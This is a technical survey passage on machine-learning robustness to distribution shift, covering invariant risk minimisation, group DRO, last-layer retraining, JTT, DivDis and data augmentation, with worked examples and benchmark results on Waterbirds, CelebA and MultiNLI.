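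The colour rule with c = 0.7 has a total loss of 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the shape rule, but the colour rule's squared derivatives add up to 0.0098. The shape rule therefore scores better only if λ is above about 24.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on images with these percentages. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels, and at test time colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

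| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

No rule based on shape alone can do better than 75%, so IRM recovered most of what was possible without anyone specifying that colour was the problem. Its result may also have depended on labelled examples from the test distribution. According to Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, earlier work on this data set used a validation set of such examples to choose settings.

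The choice of environments matters too. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports an experiment in which each label had two colours, in proportions of 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ordinary training, while a greyscale model worked perfectly. IRM's result is expected if the two labels share no colours, because a rule that assigns each colour to its label is then perfect in both environments, and the penalty does not discourage it.

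### What the practical penalty overlooks

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of IRM can differ from the exact one even with unlimited data. In their example, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. Exact IRM outputs 0.8 times the shape. The practical version also follows the shape, but it outputs about 0.96 times the shape when colour agrees with shape and 0.29 times the shape when it does not.

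| Loss | Ordinary training | Exact IRM | IRM with fixed w |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Second training environment | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test, colour agrees 10% of the time | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The penalty only measures whether rescaling all the outputs together would reduce the loss. In both training environments the model is slightly too confident when colour and shape agree and not confident enough when they disagree, and these two errors cancel in the derivative. More environments of this kind would not reveal the problem, because the condition on the derivative is linear in the rate at which colour agrees with the label. A model that meets the condition at two different rates therefore meets it at every rate, including the test rate.

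All three models predict the label that the shape indicates, so they make the same number of mistakes. But their probabilities are less reliable, which matters if someone uses them to decide when to ask for help. Kamath and colleagues also identify a problem with exact IRM. Two invariant rules can still have losses that vary between environments, so the one with the lower training loss may be worse at test.

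### How many environments does it take?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model where the label is −1 or 1 and each feature is the label times a mean, plus Gaussian noise. The mean is fixed for stable features and varies across environments for unstable ones. The learner sees only a linear mixture of the features. If there are more environments than unstable features, exact IRM with a linear representation finds the best rule based on the stable features. Otherwise, it relies on unstable ones.

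Suppose two unstable features each have noise of variance 1, and their averages for the label 1 are (3, 1) in one environment and (1, 3) in another. Their sum averages 4 in both environments, so it looks stable. It also predicts the label with 99.8% accuracy, while a stable feature with an average of 1 and the same noise would reach only 84%. If both features' relations to the label reverse at test time, the sum's accuracy falls to 0.2%. A third environment with averages (2, 1) would reveal that the sum is unstable, because its average there is 3. No other linear combination of the two features has the same non-zero average in all three environments.

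This is discouraging for photographs, which probably have far more unstable features than anyone has environments. Other results require different numbers of environments because their assumptions differ. In a theorem for linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues require more than d − r + d/r environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent directions that the representation keeps. With 100 inputs, this means more than 100 environments if r is 10 and more than 52 if r is 50. In their experiments, two were often enough. Two are also enough in Peters and colleagues' theorem about disturbing all features at once, which assumes that the learner observes each feature separately rather than a mixture of them.

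For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that more data from the same environments may not help. They construct a predictor that behaves like the ideal one on inputs resembling the training data and like an ordinary model elsewhere. This predictor nearly minimises the penalised objective, because the penalty depends only on training inputs. But if the unstable relations reverse, it has almost zero accuracy on distant test inputs. They prove only that such a predictor exists, and training may not find it. The theorem does not apply to the coloured digits, because every combination of shape and colour occurs in training.

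Even for the stable features, the training environments may not determine the right decision boundary. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja et al., 2021) proves this for linear classification when the stable features stay within a bounded range in training and a gap separates the classes. Suppose every husky in training scores between 1 and 2 on two stable measurements, and every other dog scores between −2 and −1. A threshold at zero on either measurement fits every environment perfectly, but the two thresholds disagree about a test dog that scores 3 on one and −3 on the other, so no algorithm can guarantee the right answer for that dog. This ambiguity disappears if the stable features have the same range at test as in training, because boundaries that fit the training range then also fit the test range. The learner still has to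 ignore the unstable features, and the paper's method adds a penalty on the amount of information in the representation to help with this.

### How many examples in each environment?

Small samples make it hard to tell whether a relation differs between environments. If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, the difference equals two standard errors with about 100 examples from each. If the rates are 90.5% and 89.5%, that takes about 7,200 from each. Stable relations also look slightly unstable in a sample. With 100 examples per environment, a feature that agrees with the label 75% of the time in both will typically show a difference of around six percentage points by chance. A strong penalty on any difference would therefore apply to stable features too. Kamath and colleagues describe IRM as extremely fragile to sampling for this kind of reason.

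Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, proposes ordinary regularisation for this situation. The paper bounds the test loss by the training loss plus two terms. The first shrinks with more examples or a stronger penalty on complexity. The second is proportional to the average distance between the training and test environments, and nothing in training can reduce it. When losses lie between 0 and 1, the bound is useless once the average distance reaches 0.35, on a scale that goes up to 0.83, because the second term alone is then at least 1.

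The rate stated for the first term may be too optimistic, because one step of the proof multiplies the permitted error by the number of examples without a matching change in the quantity it bounds. A stronger penalty can also raise the training loss. The result is a bound for regularised learning on pooled data and does not identify any stable features. The environments affect the bound mainly through their distance from the test data.

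### Preparing for a shift of limited strength

IRM tries to remove every relation that varies. This can be wasteful if the designer expects the test environment to differ only moderately from the training environments. Anchor regression, from Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2021), lets the designer choose how much protection to buy. It uses a recorded variable, the anchor, that shifts the data from outside, such as the clinic in the weight example. The method splits each prediction error into the average error at that clinic and the remainder, and minimises

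average (remainder)² + γ · average (clinic average)².

At γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A very large γ forces the average error at every clinic towards zero.

In the weight example, if the scale reading gets weight b, the best weight for the expected weight is 1 − b. The objective is then

(1 − b)² + b² + γb²,

which is smallest at b = 1/(2 + γ). With γ = 9 it is exactly the expected squared error at a clinic whose scale is 3 kg off. In general, under a linear model, γ protects against shifts up to √γ times as strong as those in training, provided that they go in the same directions.

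| Scale error at the new clinic | γ = 1 (b = 0.33) | γ = 9 (b = 0.09) | Very large γ (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 0.67 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 3 kg | 1.56 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 10 kg | 11.67 | 1.66 | 1.00 |

The method in the last column ignores the scale completely, as invariant causal prediction would. It is the best of the three if the new scale might be 10 kg off, but the worst if the new scale is at least as accurate as the old ones.

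This resembles distributionally robust optimisation, except that the training environments determine the directions of the shift and the designer chooses only its size. It helps a designer who knows roughly how much worse the scales will get. It gives no protection if the new clinic measures height wrongly, because neither training clinic did.

### Which relation should stay the same?

Methods of this family differ in what they hold constant across environments. Some require the representation to have the same distribution everywhere, and others require this only within each class. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single requirement of this kind is right for every shift. The right one depends on why the unstable attribute is related to the label:

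- If the label influences the attribute, the stable features are independent of the attribute within each class. Owners take huskies to the snow, so pictures on snow contain more huskies, but a husky looks the same on snow as on grass. Requiring the representation to have the same distribution on snow and on grass would remove information about the breed.
- If the attribute and the label share another cause, the stable features are independent of the attribute overall, but usually not within a class. Suppose a strict labeller handles the pictures from one camera and a lenient labeller those from another. The dogs in front of the two cameras are alike, but the ones labelled "husky" look more typical in the strict labeller's pictures.
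- If the attribute affects which examples enter the data set together with the label, the requirement within each class is the right one.
- If the attribute has nothing to do with the label, both requirements are valid.

The first case needs the requirement within each class and the second needs the overall requirement, so using the same requirement every time will fail on some data set. If the stable features themselves vary between environments, for example because one clinic sees larger dogs, only comparisons made within each environment remain valid.

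Kaur and colleagues tested the requirements on photographs of toys, where the class influenced the lighting and different environments contained different toys. They required the representation to be independent of the lighting under one of four conditions.

| Compare lighting conditions within | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole data set | 72.7% |
| Each environment | 76.2% |
| Each class | 79.7% |
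| Each class and environment | 85.4% |

Based on their theory, they recommend the requirement in the last row. Even the wrong requirements gave higher accuracy than ordinary training, which reached 65.5% but did not use the lighting labels. But the wrong requirements were much more sensitive than the recommended one to the strength of the penalty, and their accuracy fell below 40% when the penalty was too strong.

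The designer therefore has to know, at least in outline, how the data were generated. In special cases the designer can infer the type of relation from the data, for example when all the relevant attributes are recorded, they all have the same type of relation to the label, and the stable features do not vary between environments. Kaur and colleagues conclude that in the more general case someone has to supply the type of relation. This requires less knowledge than drawing a complete causal diagram. Someone who knows that breed affects where owners take their dogs can choose the right comparison without knowing anything else about the photographs.

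### Do causal features transfer better on real data?

In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the basic assumption that they do, using 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables with named columns, so Nastl and Hardt could use subject knowledge to pick out the features that influence the outcome. They trained some models on only those features and others on all features, then tested both in a new domain.

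Models with all features were more accurate than models with only causal features in all 16 tasks, both in the original domain and in the new one. The drop in accuracy between domains was no smaller for the models with only causal features. Methods designed to learn invariant relations did no better than standard models trained on the causal features. The findings also held in checks for features that might have been put in the wrong category.

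One reply is that the theory guarantees good performance under the worst possible shift, while these shifts were fairly ordinary. In the weight example, too, the causal model does better only when the shift is large enough. When the scale at the new clinic is only 1 kg off, the model that uses it has an error of 0.67, compared with 1.00 for the causal model.

The causal model in the weight example loses no accuracy, so this does not explain why the causal models lost as much as the others. A likely reason is that the tables lacked some of the causes. Peters and colleagues warn that an incomplete set of direct causes may have an unstable relation to the label, and a survey rarely records everything that affects someone's income or health. The relation between causes and outcome may also have changed, for example because two states have different rules for the same benefit.

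These replies leave the theorems intact, but they weaken the practical case for using causal features by default. A designer who knows that a particular feature will stop working still has good reason to drop it. On this evidence, a designer who has only a general worry about new domains would probably do better to keep all the features.

### Keeping features that only look unstable

Invariant methods may discard a useful feature just because different places record it differently. If one clinic records dogs' weights in kilograms and another in pounds, the relation between the recorded number and a dog's health differs between the clinics, even though actual weight is related to health in the same way at both.

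*Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS* (Gu, Liao and Cai, 2026) studies this problem for hospital records, where diagnosis coding differs between sites and changes over time. In its linear model, a few hidden factors produce the many recorded variables. Some factors affect the records in the same way at every hospital, while others affect them differently at each one. Some of the factors whose effects differ still have a stable relation to the outcome.

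Unlabelled records are enough to separate factors that affect the records in the same way at every hospital from hospital-specific factors, whose effects differ, if the two kinds are uncorrelated with each other. Two hospitals can be enough, however many factors there are, as long as everything that can vary does vary between them. But unlabelled records do not show which hospital-specific factors at one hospital correspond to which at another.

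Gu and colleagues solve this with auxiliary labels, which are rough indicators that experts design to depend only on the factors relevant to the outcome. The labels work like a few dogs of known size, which would let a clinic work out whether its numbers are in kilograms or pounds. A new hospital that has such labels can use all the factors with a stable relation to the outcome. Gu and colleagues prove that a hospital without them gets the best worst-case prediction by relying only on the first kind of factor.

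## What is gained by labelling the unreliable feature?

A designer who can name the feature that will change can also label it in the training data. For the dog classifier, this means recording the background of each training photograph as well as the breed. These labels identify the feature that the classifier should not rely on, though they do not predict which backgrounds will appear at test. In the earlier calculation with two binary features, knowing which feature was unreliable raised guaranteed accuracy by at least 20 percentage points. Because labelling is expensive, much of the research is about how few labels are enough.

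### The Waterbirds data set

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the usual test case, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. The task is to distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls and puffins, from landbirds. In training, 95% of each class appears on the matching background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) lists the number of training images in each group:

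| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds. Papers report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, and an average accuracy that weights the groups by their shares of the training set. On any mixture of the four groups, a classifier's expected accuracy is at least its worst-group accuracy.

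*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports an ordinary network's accuracy for each combination of bird and background. The network correctly labelled 99.3% of landbirds on land and 96.3% of waterbirds on water, but only 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. Its average accuracy was 97.3%. Accuracy would be about 73% if the test images came only from the two small groups, where bird and background don't match.

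### Minimising the loss in the worst group

Group DRO is a version of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) that prepares for every mixture of the labelled groups instead of every distribution near the training data. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The objective is therefore to

minimise max_g R_g(f),

where R_g(f) is the average loss of f in group g. A rule that follows the background gets only 5% of the Waterbirds training images wrong, but it gets every waterbird on land wrong, so this objective gives it a very poor score.

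Always training on whichever group is currently worst can be unstable. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues therefore keeps a weight q_g for each group and changes the weights gradually. Each step works like this:

1. Pick a group g at random, pick an example from it, and compute the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
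4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to q_g.

Suppose that η is 0.01 and that the loss stays at 0.5 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for landbirds on land. After 100 updates for each group, waterbirds on land have exp(0.4), or about 1.5, times as much weight as landbirds on land. After 1,000 updates, they have about 55 times as much. In practice, the extra weight makes the network improve on waterbirds on land, which slows the growth of their weight. The method uses the group labels only during training, since the network receives just the image at test time.

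### Why group labels also need regularisation

A large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves group DRO almost nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the unstable feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the unstable feature is the presence of words like "never", which are common in contradictions.

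| Task and regularisation | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong squared penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
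| CelebA, strong squared penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 65.7% | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, the group labels made no difference on CelebA and hardly any on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds they helped by 17 points, even though both networks fitted the training data perfectly. The penalties that made group DRO work were 1,000 times the usual strength on CelebA and 10,000 times on Waterbirds. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help, but stopping training after three passes through the data did.

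Without group labels, the same regularisation lowered worst-group accuracy on both image tasks, most of all on Waterbirds, and early stopping made almost no difference on MultiNLI. The penalty forces a compromise between groups, and the group labels determine what that compromise is. Without them, training minimises the average loss, so a network that cannot fit everything fits the small groups worst. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ordinary training classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

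Small groups are also the easiest to overfit. Even with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower at test than in training, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. At C = 2 this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

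A simpler alternative to group DRO is to give each group a fixed weight, the inverse of its size. After a wider search over settings, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it gave 64.8%, lower than ordinary training, because some groups are harder to fit than others and size does not predict which.

The labels need not be perfect to be useful. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. This produced 64 groups, but group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% for ordinary training.

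This protection lowers average accuracy, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the shift. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, group DRO had an average accuracy of 93.5% on Waterbirds, about four points below ordinary training. Judging by the group accuracies above, ordinary training would fall below group DRO's guaranteed 91.4% once the two small groups made up about 28% of the test images. A designer who expects those groups to stay near 5% is better off with ordinary training.

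### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO needs a background label for every training image. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that far fewer labels can be enough, because ordinary networks often learn the stable feature even without relying on it. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on the same birds against a plain grey background.

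| Training images on the matching background | Worst-group accuracy, original backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks could recognise the birds in all three cases, but the last layer, which turns features into a label, gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore replace only the last layer, fitting the new one on a small set in which all groups are equally common. The background does not predict the label there, so giving it weight does not reduce the loss. They take the balanced set from the validation data, the images set aside for choosing settings. *SwordBench* (2026) counts 133 waterbirds on each background in that data, so a balanced set has about 532 images. The new last layer raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9%, slightly above group DRO.

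The set doesn't have to be exactly balanced. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) chose unequal group sizes for the second stage of four methods of this kind, using fewer examples from expensive groups, and found that worst-group accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, they could still recover the features for classifying pictures of clothing, but were less successful with pictures of cars and trucks. When the digit mispredicted the label in 1% of the training images, retraining worked for cars and trucks too. The Waterbirds networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large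 collection of labelled photographs, so some of their bird features may have come from there.

### Using group labels only to choose settings

Just Train Twice (JTT), a method from Liu and colleagues, uses no group labels for training. It first trains an ordinary network for a limited time and collects the training examples that network gets wrong. It then trains a second network, counting those examples many times. This works because the first network learns the background before the exceptions. On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These birds made up 19% of its errors but only about 1% of the training data.

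The exact images seem to matter less than the groups they come from. When Liu and colleagues replaced each misclassified image with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. But group counts are not always enough. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), networks trained on small selections from Waterbirds, with the same number of images from each group, reached 64.0% when the selection favoured easy images and 52.2% when it favoured hard ones.

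JTT needs group labels for tuning. If the first network trains for too long, it fits the exceptions and leaves few errors to collect, and if it stops too early, the errors contain too much else. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping time and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the results on Waterbirds collapsed:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, tuned on the worst group | Worst-group accuracy, tuned on the average |
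|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% |

LfF, discussed earlier with the coloured digits, also puts more weight on examples that are hard for a first network. CVaR DRO repeatedly trains on the examples that currently have the highest losses. None of the three methods uses group labels in training, but using them for tuning improved results on this data by 14 to 34 points.

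A fairly small number of labels can be enough for this. JTT still reached 86.9% with 119 validation images instead of about 1,200, but it fell to 76.0% when the 119 were halved. A set that small would contain only about seven waterbirds on land, so a single error changes the measured accuracy in that group by about 14 points.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared methods by the labels they use:

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
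|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| JTT | Validation set, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | Validation set, for tuning and training | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set, for tuning and training | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| Ordinary training on a balanced subset | Training and validation sets | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
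| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

Spread Spurious Attribute uses the labelled validation images to predict the groups of the training images, then applies group DRO. The balanced subset is surprisingly competitive on Waterbirds, even though it contains only 224 images there, 56 from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group labels for tuning should also train on them, and their results on these tasks support this.

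### Methods that claim to need no group labels

Lin and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, implies that no method can identify the stable feature from pooled training data alone. A method that trains without group labels therefore needs another source of information, which is often tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that virtually all methods in this literature tune on group-labelled data, even those that do not train on it. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists JTT and EIIL, which infers environments from a first model's errors, among the methods that use group labels for validation. Its own method looks for hidden groups and tunes on a substitute for worst-group accuracy.

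The other common source is an assumption about which feature the network learns first. Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*, explicitly assume that features people would consider relevant are more likely to keep predicting the label than simpler background features. They use EIIL to split the training data by the easily learned feature, and penalise differences between the two parts. They found that this improved on ordinary training even without a shifted validation set. But the assumption can be wrong, as it was for the coloured digits whose colour was the stable feature.

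The training data also have to contain examples where the unreliable feature points to the wrong label. In another experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, each digit had its own colour in 80% of the training images, and at test time every digit had a different digit's colour. Test accuracy was 97.6% when the remaining 20% of training images used other digits' colours, but only 38.7% when they used entirely new colours. With new colours, the rule "this colour means 3" is never wrong in training, so those images provide no evidence against it.

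Class labels alone allow some improvement. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites earlier work in which balancing the classes helped the worst-performing group. This is plausible when the neglected group belongs to a rare class, as waterbirds on land and blond men do, but balancing would not help a neglected group in a common class in the same way.

### Training several candidates and choosing later

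If the training data contain no exceptions, there are no minority examples to upweight. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, removed both small groups from the Waterbirds training data. Worst-group accuracy was then 7.0% for ordinary training, 26.5% for JTT and 47.1% for group DRO, all below the 50% expected from random guessing. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports a similar drop for group DRO, from 82.2% to 27.6%.

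Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, does not try to find the right rule straight away. It trains one network with several final layers, called heads, each of which makes its own predictions. The heads all have to fit the labelled training data, but they also have to differ on unlabelled test inputs. The objective is

The training objective is the sum of every head's training loss, plus λ₁ times the sum of the mutual information between each pair of heads, plus λ₂ times the sum of each head's deviation from the expected label proportions.

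The mutual information is zero when one head's predictions on the test inputs reveal nothing about the other's. If disagreement were rewarded directly, a second head could earn the reward by using the same feature as the first and giving the opposite answer on test inputs. The last term discourages heads that give almost every test input the same label.

For the huskies, one head could rely on the dog and another on the background. DivDis then selects the test photographs on which the heads disagree most, obtains their labels, and keeps the head that gets the most of them right. On Waterbirds without the small groups, two heads and 16 labels gave a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. The comparison with group DRO and JTT is somewhat uneven because those methods did not use the unlabelled test images. Last-layer retraining did use labelled images like those in the test set, and DivDis did better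 with 4 labels than last-layer retraining did with 128.

Choosing between two candidate heads takes one bit of information. If one head is always right, a single label on a photograph where they disagree is enough. If the better head is right on 80% of such photographs, labelling one at random identifies it 80% of the time, a majority of 5 labels 94% of the time, and a majority of 15 more than 99% of the time. Background labels for all 4,795 Waterbirds training images contain about 1,370 bits, even after accounting for how well bird type predicts the background. Nearly all of that information is about individual images, not about which feature to trust.

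A person can also supply the bit without a test label. Lee and colleagues trained two heads on the MNIST-CIFAR images, which combine a digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and mapped the image regions that each head used. One head used the digit and the other used the photograph. Someone who knows that the digit will stop predicting the label can choose the right head by looking at the maps for one training image.

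### When the right candidate is missing

Labels can only help pick the best of the available candidates. If every husky in training is on snow and also wears a harness, one head might rely on the snow and the other on the harness. A few labels from the test set would show which head works better, but neither uses any feature of the dog itself.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. With two heads, the better one reached 51.5% accuracy on the car-and-truck picture, hardly more than chance. Four heads raised this to 53.4%, still well below the 68.7% a model could reach by learning that picture directly. On the original CelebA task, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for JTT.

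*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the candidates depend heavily on the unlabelled data. It compares DivDis with D-BAT, which trains models one after another and rewards disagreement on every unlabelled input. Suppose the test photographs show equal numbers of huskies and greyhounds, and the background matches the breed as it did in training in a share s of them. The dog rule and the background rule then agree on those photographs and disagree on the rest. At s = 0.5 their predictions are independent, which DivDis rewards. At s = 0 they always disagree, which D-BAT rewards, but DivDis gives the pair the worst possible score because each prediction determines the other.

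On MNIST-CIFAR, each method worked best at the value of s that its objective favours, and accuracy fell by up to 30 points at other values. The designer therefore needs a rough idea of how often the old link will hold at test. The choice of architecture and pretraining also matters, since the second-best choice lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Benoit and colleagues could make either of two architectures succeed, while the other did no better than chance, by changing the unlabelled data. Using more than two candidates did not meaningfully improve results in their experiments.

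Gains can also be modest on less artificial data. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the probability of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one from 0.717 to 0.737.

### Where does worst-group accuracy stand in 2026?

The best results on the standard benchmarks have changed surprisingly little. On CelebA, group DRO reached 88.9% in 2019, while *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* reports 87.5% for last-layer retraining and between 80.7% and 85.7% for three related methods. On Waterbirds, the best results are still a little above 90%.

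Part of the reason may be that Waterbirds leaves little room for improvement. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on balanced backgrounds, so that the background did not predict the type of bird, and its worst-group accuracy was 91.9%. The test set contains 642 waterbirds on land, so an accuracy of 92% in that group has a standard error of about 1.1 points. A difference of a point or two between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

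There has been more progress on the harder version, where the small groups are missing from the training data. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy above 90% even when every training bird is on the matching background, and claims this is a new record. The method needs no labelled minority examples, but it first trains the network to produce features that do not depend on the background. The designer still has to know that the background is the problem, and supplies that knowledge before any birds are labelled.

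## When does data augmentation prepare a model for the shift?

Instead of labelling the backgrounds in the training pictures, a designer can change them. Someone cuts the huskies out of their snowy photographs, pastes them onto lawns and keeps the label "husky". The training set then contains the exceptions it lacked, and the white-pixel rule no longer fits it. This is an example of data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its examples. If t is a randomly chosen transformation, training minimises the average of

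ℓ(f(t(x)), y)

over the examples and the transformations.

This formula changes the input but keeps the label, so augmentation assumes that t never affects the correct label. That assumption relies on prior knowledge that a dog's breed stays the same when the dog moves onto a lawn, which the husky photographs cannot show. If the assumption is true and the altered examples have the distribution Q, the usual guarantee applies to the test data again, though copies of the same dog do not count as independent examples.

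Augmentation adds wrong labels to the training data if the transformation changes an example's correct label. Random colour changes do little harm to a dog classifier, but they would hide whether a tomato is ripe. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a case from earlier work in which swapping the colours in a photograph of a bird can make it look like a different kind of bird.

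### Randomising one input or both

In the earlier two-feature example, the model predicts the label x₁ as a·x₁ + b·x₂, and x₂ equals x₁ in training but −x₁ at test. Suppose the designer replaces x₂ in the training data with a random number that has mean zero and no relation to x₁. If m is the average of x₁² and v is the average square of the random number, the average squared error is

(1 − a)²·m + b²·v.

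This is zero only at a = 1 and b = 0, and that model makes no errors at test. The weighted penalty still left b at 0.1 when k was 9. Replacing x₂ in one example out of a hundred would be enough, because only a = 1 and b = 0 fit both the altered and the unaltered examples. But a designer who randomises x₁ by mistake gets a = 0 and b = 1, and a squared test error of 4x₁², which is four times the error of a model that ignores both features.

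A milder augmentation adds noise to the inputs instead of replacing them. If both inputs get independent noise with variance s², the average squared error is

(1 − a − b)²·m + s²·(a² + b²).

The second term is the ordinary squared penalty, so training again chooses a = b and predicts 0 for every test input. If only x₂ gets noise, the second term is s²·b², and training chooses a = 1 and b = 0. Augmentation that treats all inputs alike can therefore be just another complexity penalty. Augmentation carries information about the shift when the designer chooses which input to disturb.

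### Training on the wrong kind of noise

Even when a transformation clearly preserves the label, it may not be the one that occurs at test time. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a separate image network on each of several distortions, including blur, low contrast and two kinds of noise. Each network consistently did better than people on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to chance (about 6% accuracy, with 16 classes) on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look similar to people.

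Training on more distortions did not solve this. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight distortions each, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. Both networks handled their eight distortions well but reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on the missing noise, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it. A designer who knows that the test pictures will be noisy, but not what kind of noise they will contain, may therefore gain very little from adding noise to the training pictures.

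### Broader mixtures of transformations

AugMix applies one to three random operations, such as a rotation, a shift or a reduction in the number of colour levels, to each of three copies of an image. It then averages the copies with random weights and blends the result with the original image, which keeps the mixture from differing too much from the original. An extra loss term penalises the network for making different predictions for the original and two such mixtures.

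The usual tests are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, to standard test images at five strengths. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded from AugMix operations that overlap with these corruptions, such as changes in brightness and contrast. AugMix still reduced one network's error on CIFAR-10-C from 26.9% to 11.2%. Random operations alone reduced it to 17.0%, and adding the mixing step reduced it to 13.1%.

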